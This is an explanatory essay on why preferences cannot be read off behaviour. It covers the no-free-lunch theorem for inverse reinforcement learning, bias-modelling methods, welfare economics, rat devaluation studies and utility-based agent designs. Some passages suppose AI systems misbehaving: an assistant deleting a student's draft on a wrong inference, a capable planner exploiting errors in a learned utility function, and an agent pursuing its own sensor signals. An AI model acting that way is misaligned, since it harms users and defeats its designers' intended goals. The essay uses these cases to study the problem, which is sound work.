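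Suppose café A has coffee half the time on weekdays and never on Sundays, while café B always has tea. The agent goes to A on weekdays and to B on Sundays. All the pairs below produce this routine.

| Planner | Reward function | Weekday advice from someone who believes this |
|---|---|---|
| Treats an even chance as a 90 per cent chance | Coffee 10, tea 6, nothing 0 | Go to B |
| Perfect | Coffee 10, tea 4, nothing 0 | Go to A |
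| Perfect | 1 for going to A on a weekday or B on a Sunday, 0 for anything else | Go to A |
| Perfectly perverse, always picking the lowest reward | −1 for going to A on a weekday or B on a Sunday, 0 for anything else | Go anywhere but A |
| Goes to A on weekdays and B on Sundays whatever the reward | 0 for everything | None |

An agent that overrates its chances is making a mistake, and one that values tea at only 4 has a different taste. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three explanations, which require no knowledge of cafés or drinks, degenerate. For any policy, an observer can invent a reward for exactly what the agent does and assume it plans perfectly. The observer can also reverse both parts, so that the agent hates everything it does and always chooses what it hates. The third explanation is that the agent wants nothing and acts only from habit.

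Their first theorem is a "no free lunch" result, meaning a proof that no method works without assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, it is enough to pick a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns the policy. The second part of the theorem is that any planner able to produce the policy does so for at least one reward function. The café agent's routine is therefore compatible with loving tea or hating both drinks, given a suitable planner.

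The same ambiguity affects judgements about manipulation. If adverts lead a man to buy something he used to ignore, an observer can say either that he plans well and now wants the product, or that his wants are unchanged and the adverts have disrupted his planning. Both accounts fit his behaviour with and without the adverts, but only the second implies that the adverts have made him act against his own preferences.

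### How much harm the ambiguity can do

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, leaves some ambiguity even when the observer knows how the agent plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines rewards only up to a "potential" that depends on the agent's situation, however much data the observer has. The potential is like a deposit that the agent receives on arriving at a place and pays back on leaving. With a suitable allowance for delay, these deposits add the same amount to every route from a given starting point, so they never change which route is best.

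This kind of ambiguity is fairly mild. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2021 proof showed that watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments removes all of it except a constant. An unknown planner is a harder problem, because a planner that ignores its reward function can reproduce the agent's behaviour in any number of environments.

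Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy someone actually follows. A helper who can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the helper must take the agent to café A or café B. If the helper always picks A, the agent's true reward could be −1 for A and 1 for B, for the maximum regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst case to 1, and no other method does better.

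This bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict how a typical helper would do. It comes from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about learning from corrupted rewards. A reviewer for the 2018 machine-learning conference NeurIPS thought that applying the theorem to preferences hadn't taken much work, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

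### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

A natural response is to apply Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Their second theorem, which they state informally, makes two claims:

- The degenerate pairs are simpler than any pair that a sensible person would accept.
- Reversing both parts of a sensible pair gives another pair of about the same complexity, with the opposite reward function.

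The argument for the first claim is that any pair that explains the policy also produces it when the planner is applied to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code are enough to turn the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. For example, the code for a reward function that rewards exactly what the agent does runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within a few bits of the minimum complexity.

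A sensible pair seems to need more information because it has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to include answers to questions on which people disagree. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that a sensible pair needs more information as a conjecture. Their other evidence is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from errors and haven't found one.

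The claim about reversal is better supported. A program that picks the highest score is about as long as one that picks the lowest, and changing every sign in a list of scores hardly makes the list longer.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its reward function takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet that requirement by describing the café agent as wanting nothing on weekdays and, on Sundays, wanting to do exactly what it does.

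### Could simplicity be enough after all?

A critic replied in 2019 that the sensible pair may well be complicated, but the policy is complicated too, and the sensible pair only needs to be the shortest way to produce it. If people do act by applying a biased planner to a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may consist of those two parts. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain the sensible pair plus a few more lines, so the sensible pair would be the simplest by a small margin.

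The critic also thought that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and some of these combinations are degenerate too, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, whatever the starting conditions. Yet most philosophers of science wouldn't conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to the laws of physics.

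Defenders of the theorem answered that a sensible pair contains facts that the policy doesn't, such as how far each of a person's choices falls short of her best option by her own preferences. They compared the pairs to two files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture and a second one. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the file with both has to be longer.

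The critic objected that this assumes what it needs to prove. On this view, if the facts about mistakes follow easily from the shortest program for the person's behaviour, they add almost nothing to its length. The defenders conceded that this was possible, but pointed out that nobody has found a simple way to derive those facts from the program. The NeurIPS reviewer had raised a similar doubt about an earlier version of the paper, but found the response persuasive. The answer depends partly on how brains produce behaviour. If a brain doesn't use anything like a reward function, there is no reason to expect one in the shortest program for its behaviour.

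The reversed pair is harder for the critic to dismiss. The critic answered that anyone can insert a double negation into any theory, and that simplicity still works in other fields. But a double negation in a physical theory leaves its predictions unchanged, whereas a helper discards the planner and acts on the reward function alone. If the pair is reversed, the helper predicts the person's behavior perfectly and then gives her the opposite of what she wants.

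Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example of opposite rewards. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, although the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

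If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. If Alice is human, we could watch what she does when she already knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we make many assumptions about people when we interpret this kind of evidence.

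### Assuming particular biases

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. People routinely judge whether others are acting irrationally, and often agree. Since observation alone can't produce these judgements, people must share some normative assumptions.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, made such assumptions explicit by writing a short list of likely errors into the planner. The agent may have false beliefs, act partly at random, or discount the future hyperbolically. The simplest form of hyperbolic discounting divides a reward's value by one plus the delay in days. An agent that does this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. But it prefers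 $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then changes its mind on the thirtieth day and takes the $100.

In one scenario, a woman called Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she only wanted a doughnut, but it makes sense if she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation.

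Suppose the café is worth 21 to her and a doughnut 10. One doughnut shop is two steps away, another is three, and the café is five. If each step counts as one unit of delay, the nearer shop is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, at the start and the café 21/6, or 3.5, so she sets off for the café. By the time she reaches the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 10, while the café, two steps further, is worth only 7. Beth, who has similar preferences but can predict her own behaviour, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

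Evans and colleagues' program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, given the agent's route. In one test, an agent chose doughnuts on two trips and on another took a longer route to the vegetarian café to avoid a doughnut shop. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could only treat the café trip as random.

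The researchers also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. Their answers as a group were about as uncertain as the program's output. Because the agent was invented, the test could show only that the program's reasoning somewhat resembles people's, not that either had found a real person's preference.

The method works badly if the real bias is missing from the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Her bias is underestimating how long the work will take, but a program that could explain errors only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete her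 draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

If the observer does know the bias, the bias can reveal preferences that rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker near a hole that makes the rewards risky to reach. A rational walker keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so his route doesn't show which one he prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

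### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a list of biases by training a neural network to imitate the planner. The no-free-lunch theorem means that this can't work without some assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In separate versions, they also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to being a perfect planner.

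They tested both versions on simulated walkers in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers were short-sighted, for instance, and others were overconfident about where their moves would take them. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how much real reward a perfect planner would collect by following it, as a percentage of the maximum.

| What the observer assumes | Average score over 12 kinds of walker |
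|---|---|
| The walker plans perfectly | 67% |
| The walker is noisily rational, so better moves are more likely | 80% |
| The walker is close to perfect, and the network learns the rest | 86% |
| The walker's rewards in some tasks are known, and the network learns the planner from them | 90% |

Learning the planner therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network could plan only approximately. For a walker that planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm scored 98 per cent, while the learned planners scored about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than its flexibility raised them. Their own averages suggest that this depends on the walker, since the exact algorithm averaged only 72 per cent over all twelve and did very badly with some of those that moved partly at random.

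The result most relevant to the theorem came from removing the assumption that the walker is close to perfect. The network then correctly predicted 72 per cent of a perfect walker's moves on new grids, up from 64. But the reward function it inferred was almost useless as an account of what the walker wanted, since acting on it earned only about 3 per cent of the maximum reward.

### Ascribing the goal an agent pursues well

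Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, has proposed a rule for choosing a goal directly. It favours goals that the agent pursues well, with a penalty for complicated ones. For a candidate utility function U, we can write one version of the rule as

score of U = log₂ (1 / share of random policies that do at least as well by U) − K(U),

where the first term is Yudkowsky's optimisation power, counted over policies, and K(U) is again the length of the shortest program.

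Suppose an agent makes 40 choices between two options each, and the shortest description of these choices is a 40-bit list of them. A reward for exactly what the agent did gets 40 bits for success, because only one policy in 2⁴⁰ does as well, but describing it takes 40 bits. Subtracting these leaves a score of about 0. A constant reward gets 0 bits for success, because every policy does equally well. So does a reward under which the agent hates everything it does, because every policy does at least as well as the agent's own. But a goal that takes 10 bits to describe, and that only one random policy in 2³⁰ serves as well as the agent's does, scores 30 − 10 = 20.

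The rule therefore rejects all three degenerate explanations and the reversed version of a sensible pair. It relies on the assumption that agents are generally good at getting what they want, which is itself normative. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Smoking is a simple goal that this person pursues very successfully, so the rule is likely to treat it as what she wants. The score also depends on the programming language, how we draw the random policies, and what the agent believes about the results of its actions.

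### Recent results

Research published in 2025 and 2026 mostly assumes part of the description of the agent and investigates how much of the rest an observer can recover. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone still discovering what she likes. If the observer knows only that her average loss from poor choices will shrink towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best for her but nothing general about the others. For example, a customer who orders coffee every day from the start may like only coffee, or she may like all the drinks equally.

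The observer can learn more if a person's choices settle into noisy rationality, the exponential rule with competence β that MacDermott and colleagues fitted to the mouse. If she ends up ordering coffee three times as often as tea, she values coffee more by (ln 3)/β, which is about 1.1 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 2. The observer can learn from her less preferred choices because he knows exactly how they depend on her preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rationality doesn't capture the limits on how real people think.

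*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to training data made up of people's judgements of language models' answers. It varies the assumed rationality from one judgement to the next instead of using a single β. When a question tends to mislead people, developers can then still get useful data from those who avoided the error, although the method needs some way of recognising the error.

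Other researchers assume that the environment or the agent's goal is known. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the observer has an accurate model of the environment and infers the limits of a user's memory, which explain some apparently irrational choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with known rewards. If we assume that a tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, we can infer her beliefs from her choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) warns that an observer also can't fully determine an agent's model of the world from its behaviour, which limits how well the observer can predict the agent in new conditions.

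*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can fail to detect even a very simple bias. Suppose a coffee machine makes a good cup half the time. A customer enjoys every good cup but also mistakes 40 per cent of the bad cups for good ones, so 70 per cent of her cups seem good. An unbiased customer who starts with the same beliefs, but uses a machine that makes a good cup 70 per cent of the time, has the same probability as her of making any given sequence of choices. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which customer is biased.

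An observer can detect some biases by intervening. A customer with confirmation bias who is confident that a coffee machine is good will dismiss most of its bad cups. If the observer makes the machine fail many times in a row, an unbiased customer gives up on it while the biased customer keeps using it. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough failures make the chance of misidentifying the customer as small as the observer likes, if the customer was confident enough at the start. But the test can't distinguish an unbiased customer from one whose only bias is to overlook some good cups, because both notice every bad cup. It also assumes the observer already knows that both customers want good coffee, so the observer learns only how they process their experience.

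### The rational agent inside the person

Economists face the same problem when they advise governments on what would make people better off. The traditional approach, revealed preference, assumes that people choose what they prefer, which amounts to assuming a perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation but point out that failing to achieve a goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

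Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a cafeteria the standard example of this difficulty. Customers choosing between cake and fruit are more likely to take whichever comes first in the display. Behavioural welfare economics tries to find the preferences people would show if they made no errors. For Thaler and Sunstein, these are what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Other economists have proposed correcting patients' answers about medical gambles for known biases, such as giving too much weight to losses. Their reasoning is the same as that of Evans and colleagues, but they correct for a different list of biases.

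In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before the person acts on them. The three argue that economists have given no psychological account of this inner agent and no reason to expect perfect reasoning to produce consistent preferences.

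A cafeteria customer with unlimited attention, reasoning ability and self-control may still want cake more when it is at the front. She has no false beliefs about the cake and has made no error of logic, so it is unclear what there is to correct. Hume would have said that her desire isn't contrary to reason. This objection goes further than the no-free-lunch theorem, which allows that a person may have one true reward function that observers can't identify. On Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's view, there may be no such function.

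The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the econ within* (2016) that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent, by treating the corrected preferences as evidence of what would be good for the person. If someone orders a dish because the menu doesn't say it contains an ingredient she is allergic to, she has made a mistake, whatever her psychology is like. This defence works well for false beliefs, but it doesn't determine whether the cafeteria customer would be better off with cake or fruit.

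In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that avoids hidden preferences. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, in any circumstance the economist accepts as relevant. If a customer's choice between cake and fruit depends on which is displayed first, the method doesn't rank them. If she never chooses a stale roll when either is available, both rank above the roll. The economist can get a fuller ranking by excluding circumstances in which she misunderstood her options, such as a day when the labels were wrong. Excluding the days when cake came first would need a different justification, because she understood her options on those days too.

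Sunstein replied to Sugden in 2018 that many practical cases are easier than the cafeteria example. A driver who asks for directions has already decided where she wants to go, and many people who struggle with self-control say they would welcome help. He accepted that some people have no settled preference before they choose, and that their own judgement may then not show which option is better for them.

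This reply gives more weight to the smoker's statement that she wants to quit than to her smoking. Her words are also behaviour, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them, and an observer could suppose that she only says what her doctor wants to hear. To believe her, the observer must assume that she knows what she wants and is willing to say so. If she has also paid for a course to help her stop, that assumption is more plausible than the theory that smoking is all she wants.

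## Do real agents have a separate part that holds their preferences?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubted that there is a consistent rational agent inside each person. The same doubt applies to animals and machines. A utility function may describe everything an agent does even if nothing inside the agent stores or calculates it. Anyone who wants to change the agent's goals needs to know whether some part of the agent stores or calculates the function.

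### Describing a utility function and containing one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists for any agent whose preferences satisfy their four axioms. In an online discussion of the theorem, one participant concluded that a highly intelligent AI must therefore have a utility function. Another replied that the theorem only shows that such a function exists mathematically, and that the AI might not know the function or be able to calculate it.

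Suppose engineers build two machines that choose between lotteries over coffee, tea and nothing, with the chances in steps of 10 per cent. There are 66 such lotteries and 2,145 pairs of them. The first machine stores the utilities 10, 6 and 0 and compares expected utilities. The second stores a list of 2,145 answers, one for each pair, and looks up the right one. If the engineers filled in the list correctly, the two machines always make the same choices, and the same utility function describes both, although only the first machine contains it.

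If the engineers want both machines to value tea at 4, they change one number in the first machine, but the second has no separate component that holds its goal, so they have to find and change 165 of its 2,145 answers. They reverse 121 of them and add or remove indifference in the other 44. If they miss a few, the machine may end up with circular preferences that no utility function describes. Another participant in the discussion concluded that if an AI system only behaves as if it had a utility function, nobody can make it safe by correcting that function.

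An agent can have a separate part that holds its preferences even when no utility function describes it. Suppose a third machine has one list that ranks drinks by safety and another that ranks them by taste, and it uses the taste list only when drinks are exactly equally safe. No improvement in taste makes up for any added risk, so the machine violates the continuity axiom. Its designers could still rewrite either list without changing anything else.

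The person who started the discussion thought that less intelligent organisms are easier to describe with a utility function than people are, which would be odd if having one were part of being intelligent. One reply was that simpler organisms have fewer options, and that a person with only a cat's options would look equally simple. Another was that an agent with a single utility function can still pursue several things at once. For example, suppose a shopper can have ten pieces of fruit, and their utility is the square root of the number of apples plus the square root of the number of oranges. Five of each gives a utility of about 4.5 and ten apples about 3.2, so the shopper buys a mixture.

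### The robot and the wasp

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on why people attribute goals to things, describes a robot that rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. An observer would probably say that it wants to eliminate blue objects. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram on every visit and leaves the projector alone. If someone fits a lens that swaps blue and yellow, the robot starts shooting yellow objects and does nothing to prevent or compensate for the change.

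The essay then gives the robot human-level intelligence in a side module, which can learn about the robot only by watching it. The module may understand holograms perfectly and may be ashamed that the robot now shoots yellow things, but the robot keeps running the same few instructions. A more careful description of its goal, such as minimising whatever looks blue to the present camera except holograms, would only be fitted to its past behaviour. The essay concludes that the robot executes behaviours and doesn't maximise anything. Its builders had a goal, perhaps to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, but they never put it into the code.

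In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves the same way but has a utility function. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It too shoots at holograms, because its model can't represent a projector. So shooting at a hologram doesn't by itself show that a robot has no utility function.

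An engineer could tell the two robots apart by trying to change their goals. Reversing the sign of the second robot's utilities will make it protect blue things. It will stop shooting blue cells, and will create them if it knows how. Reversing the colour test in the first robot would only make it shoot everything that isn't blue. Dai's own point was that even the second robot's goal is about cells that don't exist outside its model, so finding the utility function still doesn't settle what the robot wants in the real world.

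A participant in the discussion of the theorem compared the two kinds of system to kettles. One kettle is made of a substance that can take any shape, and a separate gadget holds it in the form of a kettle. It boils water like any other kettle while the gadget works, but it could turn into a toaster if the gadget fails. Similarly, a fault could redirect a general problem-solver aimed at chess to another goal, whereas a program that can only play chess could not pursue one. An observer who watched both win games would have no reason to expect this difference.

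The usual example is *Sphex*, a genus of digging wasp. The wasp brings a paralysed insect to its nest, leaves it at the entrance while it inspects the inside, and then drags it in. If an experimenter moves the insect a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the nest again. By some accounts it will do this endlessly. When undisturbed, the wasp seems to be working for the survival of its young, but a planner with that goal would skip the second inspection. The philosopher Fred Keijzer showed in *The Sphex story* (2013) that retellings simplify the original observations, in which some wasps stopped repeating the inspection and took the prey straight in.

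The variation among wasps fits the view in *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) that agency is a set of capacities that systems have to different degrees. The capacities listed are representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and acting independently. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. On this view, it is more useful to ask which changes in its circumstances the larva can respond to than whether it has a separate store of preferences.

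### What rats do when the food turns bad

Psychologists have tested this by changing what a rat wants without changing what it knows. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on both knowledge of what the action causes and the value of the result, as *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* explains. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal's behaviour should be explained by belief and desire only if experiments show that the two produce it together.

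In the classic experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind for free. The rats got the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and alternately within each session in the second. The researchers then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the method. The rats ate the food and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, and after several such pairings they ate less of the food.

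Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food. Because the lever now produced nothing, no rat could have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant. Illness can't explain the difference either, since both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

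If training had only linked seeing the lever to pressing it, the later illness could not have weakened that link, because the lever played no part in the illness. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad.

A second kind of experiment changes what the animal knows without changing what it wants. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how researchers train an animal to press a lever for food, then deliver the same food whether or not it presses. The animal still likes the food but presses less. Together the two experiments show that knowledge and desire can each change without the other, just as the café agent could get better information about the odds and still value tea at 6.

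But the rats' desires are less unified than a single utility function. In experiments that paired sugar with illness only once, Balleine and Dickinson found that rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. The illness alone hadn't changed the value that controlled their lever pressing; they had to taste the sugar to discover that it was now unpleasant. Robert Rescorla then found that rats pressed less even without tasting the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that in their equipment the rats had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever, whereas in Rescorla's the lever was the last step.

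To test whether the position of the action mattered, they trained half of a group of thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half to do the reverse. After a session in which the actions earned sugar water, eight rats received the injection immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

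Without that second taste, the rats kept starting a sequence they were reluctant to finish. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to two processes. Cues close to the reward lose their attraction as soon as the reward is devalued, while earlier actions depend on a value the rat learns by experience. If they are right, a single value for sugar would not predict the rats' behavior at both steps.

### When practice turns an action into a habit

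Adams and Dickinson's result depends on how long the animals train. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that rats normally respond to a change in a reward's value after limited training but stop doing so after extended training. By then the action has become a habit, and the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of the food's current value.

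Neuroscientists often model the two kinds of control with two methods from reinforcement learning. One predicts what pressing would produce and how good that would be. The other keeps a running score for pressing, based on the rewards it has produced in the past. The table shows both methods for a food that is worth 8 to a rat until illness lowers its value to −5.

| Stage | Value of pressing by looking ahead | Stored score for pressing |
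|---|---|---|
| After training | 8 | 8 |
| After the illness, before any more pressing | −5 | 8 |
| After pressing has produced the food several more times | −5 | Falling towards −5 |

The stored score combines what the action leads to with how much the animal wants that outcome, so a change in the want alone doesn't change the score. Looking ahead keeps the two separate but takes more time and memory. *Stimulus control of habits* reports the pattern in the last two rows. Rats learned which of two levers to press for food in response to each of two cues, and then some acquired an aversion to the food. When pressing produced nothing, these rats pressed as much as the others and still chose the lever that matched the cue. They pressed less than the others only when the levers delivered the food again.

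Damage to the brain can remove one kind of control and leave the other. In the 2003 study, rats with lesions in the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, ignored the value of the food even after brief training. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, lesions in the neighbouring infralimbic cortex instead prevent habits from forming. This is good evidence for two partly separate systems, though according to the review they probably interact in a healthy animal. It doesn't show that the prelimbic cortex stores the rat's preferences, since damage to an area that combines knowledge with value would produce the same result.

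Long practice doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed a lever. After extended training, the rats were still sensitive to the value of the food and, if anything, seemed to become more sensitive.

Researchers have had more trouble finding the effect in people. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, images showed participants which key would earn M&Ms and which would earn Fritos. Some trained for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* later reported five failed attempts to produce habits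 through extra training, including attempts to repeat this experiment. Two other research groups also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result.

Two of these groups noticed that many participants kept pressing even after one day of training, and suggested that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full can want M&Ms for later, or think that the experimenter would like to see a high score. They therefore replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three, the extra training had no effect, and most people pressed the costly key less. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Similarly, in the data from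 the two earlier studies, people for whom eating the snack had devalued it less looked more habitual.

This is a laboratory case of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because continued pressing may come from either a planning failure or a preference that the experimenter hasn't noticed. People may still have habits of this kind. In other experiments, people who had to respond very quickly gave their well-practised answers even when these were now wrong, but answered correctly when they had more time.

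### Can engineers plug in any goal?

Engineers can build the separation into a machine deliberately. In a fully modular design, the agent repeats the same steps:

1. Update an estimate of the state of the world from the latest observations.
2. Generate a list of possible plans.
3. Use a model of the world to predict what each plan would lead to.
4. Score each prediction with the utility function.
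5. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

The utility function appears only in step 4, so an engineer could replace it with any other function that takes the same kind of input without changing the rest of the code. This works well for chess because the rules define both what a position is and what counts as a win. But even chess programs can rarely search to the end of the game, so they need a second function that estimates how promising an unfinished position is. Experts wrote that function for Deep Blue, and later programs learned theirs.

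A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, argued that this design won't work for complicated goals in the real world. The design assumes that somebody can supply a function that gives any situation a sensible score. If a machine is supposed to fill the universe with paperclips and its function scores what it sees, the programmer has to know in advance what a universe full of paperclips would look like through the machine's cameras. The machine would also lose utility whenever it looked away from its paperclips to make more, and a new camera could make the function useless.

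The function could instead score the machine's internal estimate of the world, which can include paperclips that are out of sight. But a learning machine builds its own concepts and may replace them with better ones. To write the function beforehand, the programmer would have to know how a machine far more intelligent than any living person will represent a paperclip. The contributor concluded that a capable agent will have to learn its utility function from examples, in terms of its own world model, and that its experiences can therefore change its preferences. He admitted he couldn't prove this.

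A learned utility function can still be a separate component, with its own network and training data. But it is much harder to transfer, because one agent learned it in terms of its own concepts, and an agent with different concepts can't interpret it. The argument therefore casts doubt on whether any planner can be combined with any goal.

Learning also makes the effective goal depend on how good the planner is. Suppose a learned function correctly scores 999 out of 1,000 plans between 0 and 10, but gives 50 to one strange plan that is worth nothing. A weak planner that examines ten plans at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the strange plan, while a planner that examines all 1,000 will always choose it. The better planner therefore scores higher on the learned function but does worse by the standard its designers intended.

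The contributor expected such an agent to become incoherent, since its plans would exploit random errors in the function. He found this somewhat reassuring because incoherence would limit how effectively the agent could pursue any goal. A commenter replied that the agent would remain perfectly coherent, because choosing the best action according to *any* utility function is coherent. A broken function would look like a strange new goal. For example, if the function came to depend only on the signals from the agent's sensors, the agent could pursue those signals steadily and competently.

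The commenter is right about an agent whose function has stopped changing. If learning keeps changing the function, the agent may pursue one thing on Monday and undo it on Tuesday, and no single utility function over drinks or paperclips will describe its behavior for the whole week. But the reply still leaves little reason for reassurance, since nothing guarantees that a faulty function will keep changing.

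The contributor also questioned whether the threat of money pumps would force agents to become consistent. In a complicated world, working out a fully consistent utility function takes an enormous amount of computation, and so does finding the series of trades that would exploit a small inconsistency. An agent can protect itself with far less computation by refusing to trade with anyone to whom it keeps losing, as the stamp collector with circular preferences might do after losing thirty cents.

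### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Whatever preferences a language model has must come from its training, because nobody writes a utility function into it. The model first learns to predict text, and further training then makes it a more useful assistant. Developers can change its apparent preferences by training it again, but this alters the same network that stores its knowledge and skills.

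Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in language models' choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first option counted as indifferent. They then fitted a statistical model to the answers that gives each state an average utility and a spread around it, which allows for choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

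The larger and more capable a model was, the better the fitted utilities predicted its answers and the rarer circular preferences became. The largest were the leading models of early 2025 and before, such as GPT-4o, and their probability of a circular preference was below 1 per cent. They also tended to value a lottery at close to the expected utility of its prizes. When they could answer in their own words, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

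Consistent answers only show that a utility function describes the model, as one described the machine with 2,145 stored answers. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. The classifiers did poorly with small models and much better with large ones, so large models seem to represent how much they favour an outcome. But a classifier can pick up information that a model never uses, so this doesn't show that the representation controls the choice, or that an engineer could replace it without affecting the model's other abilities.

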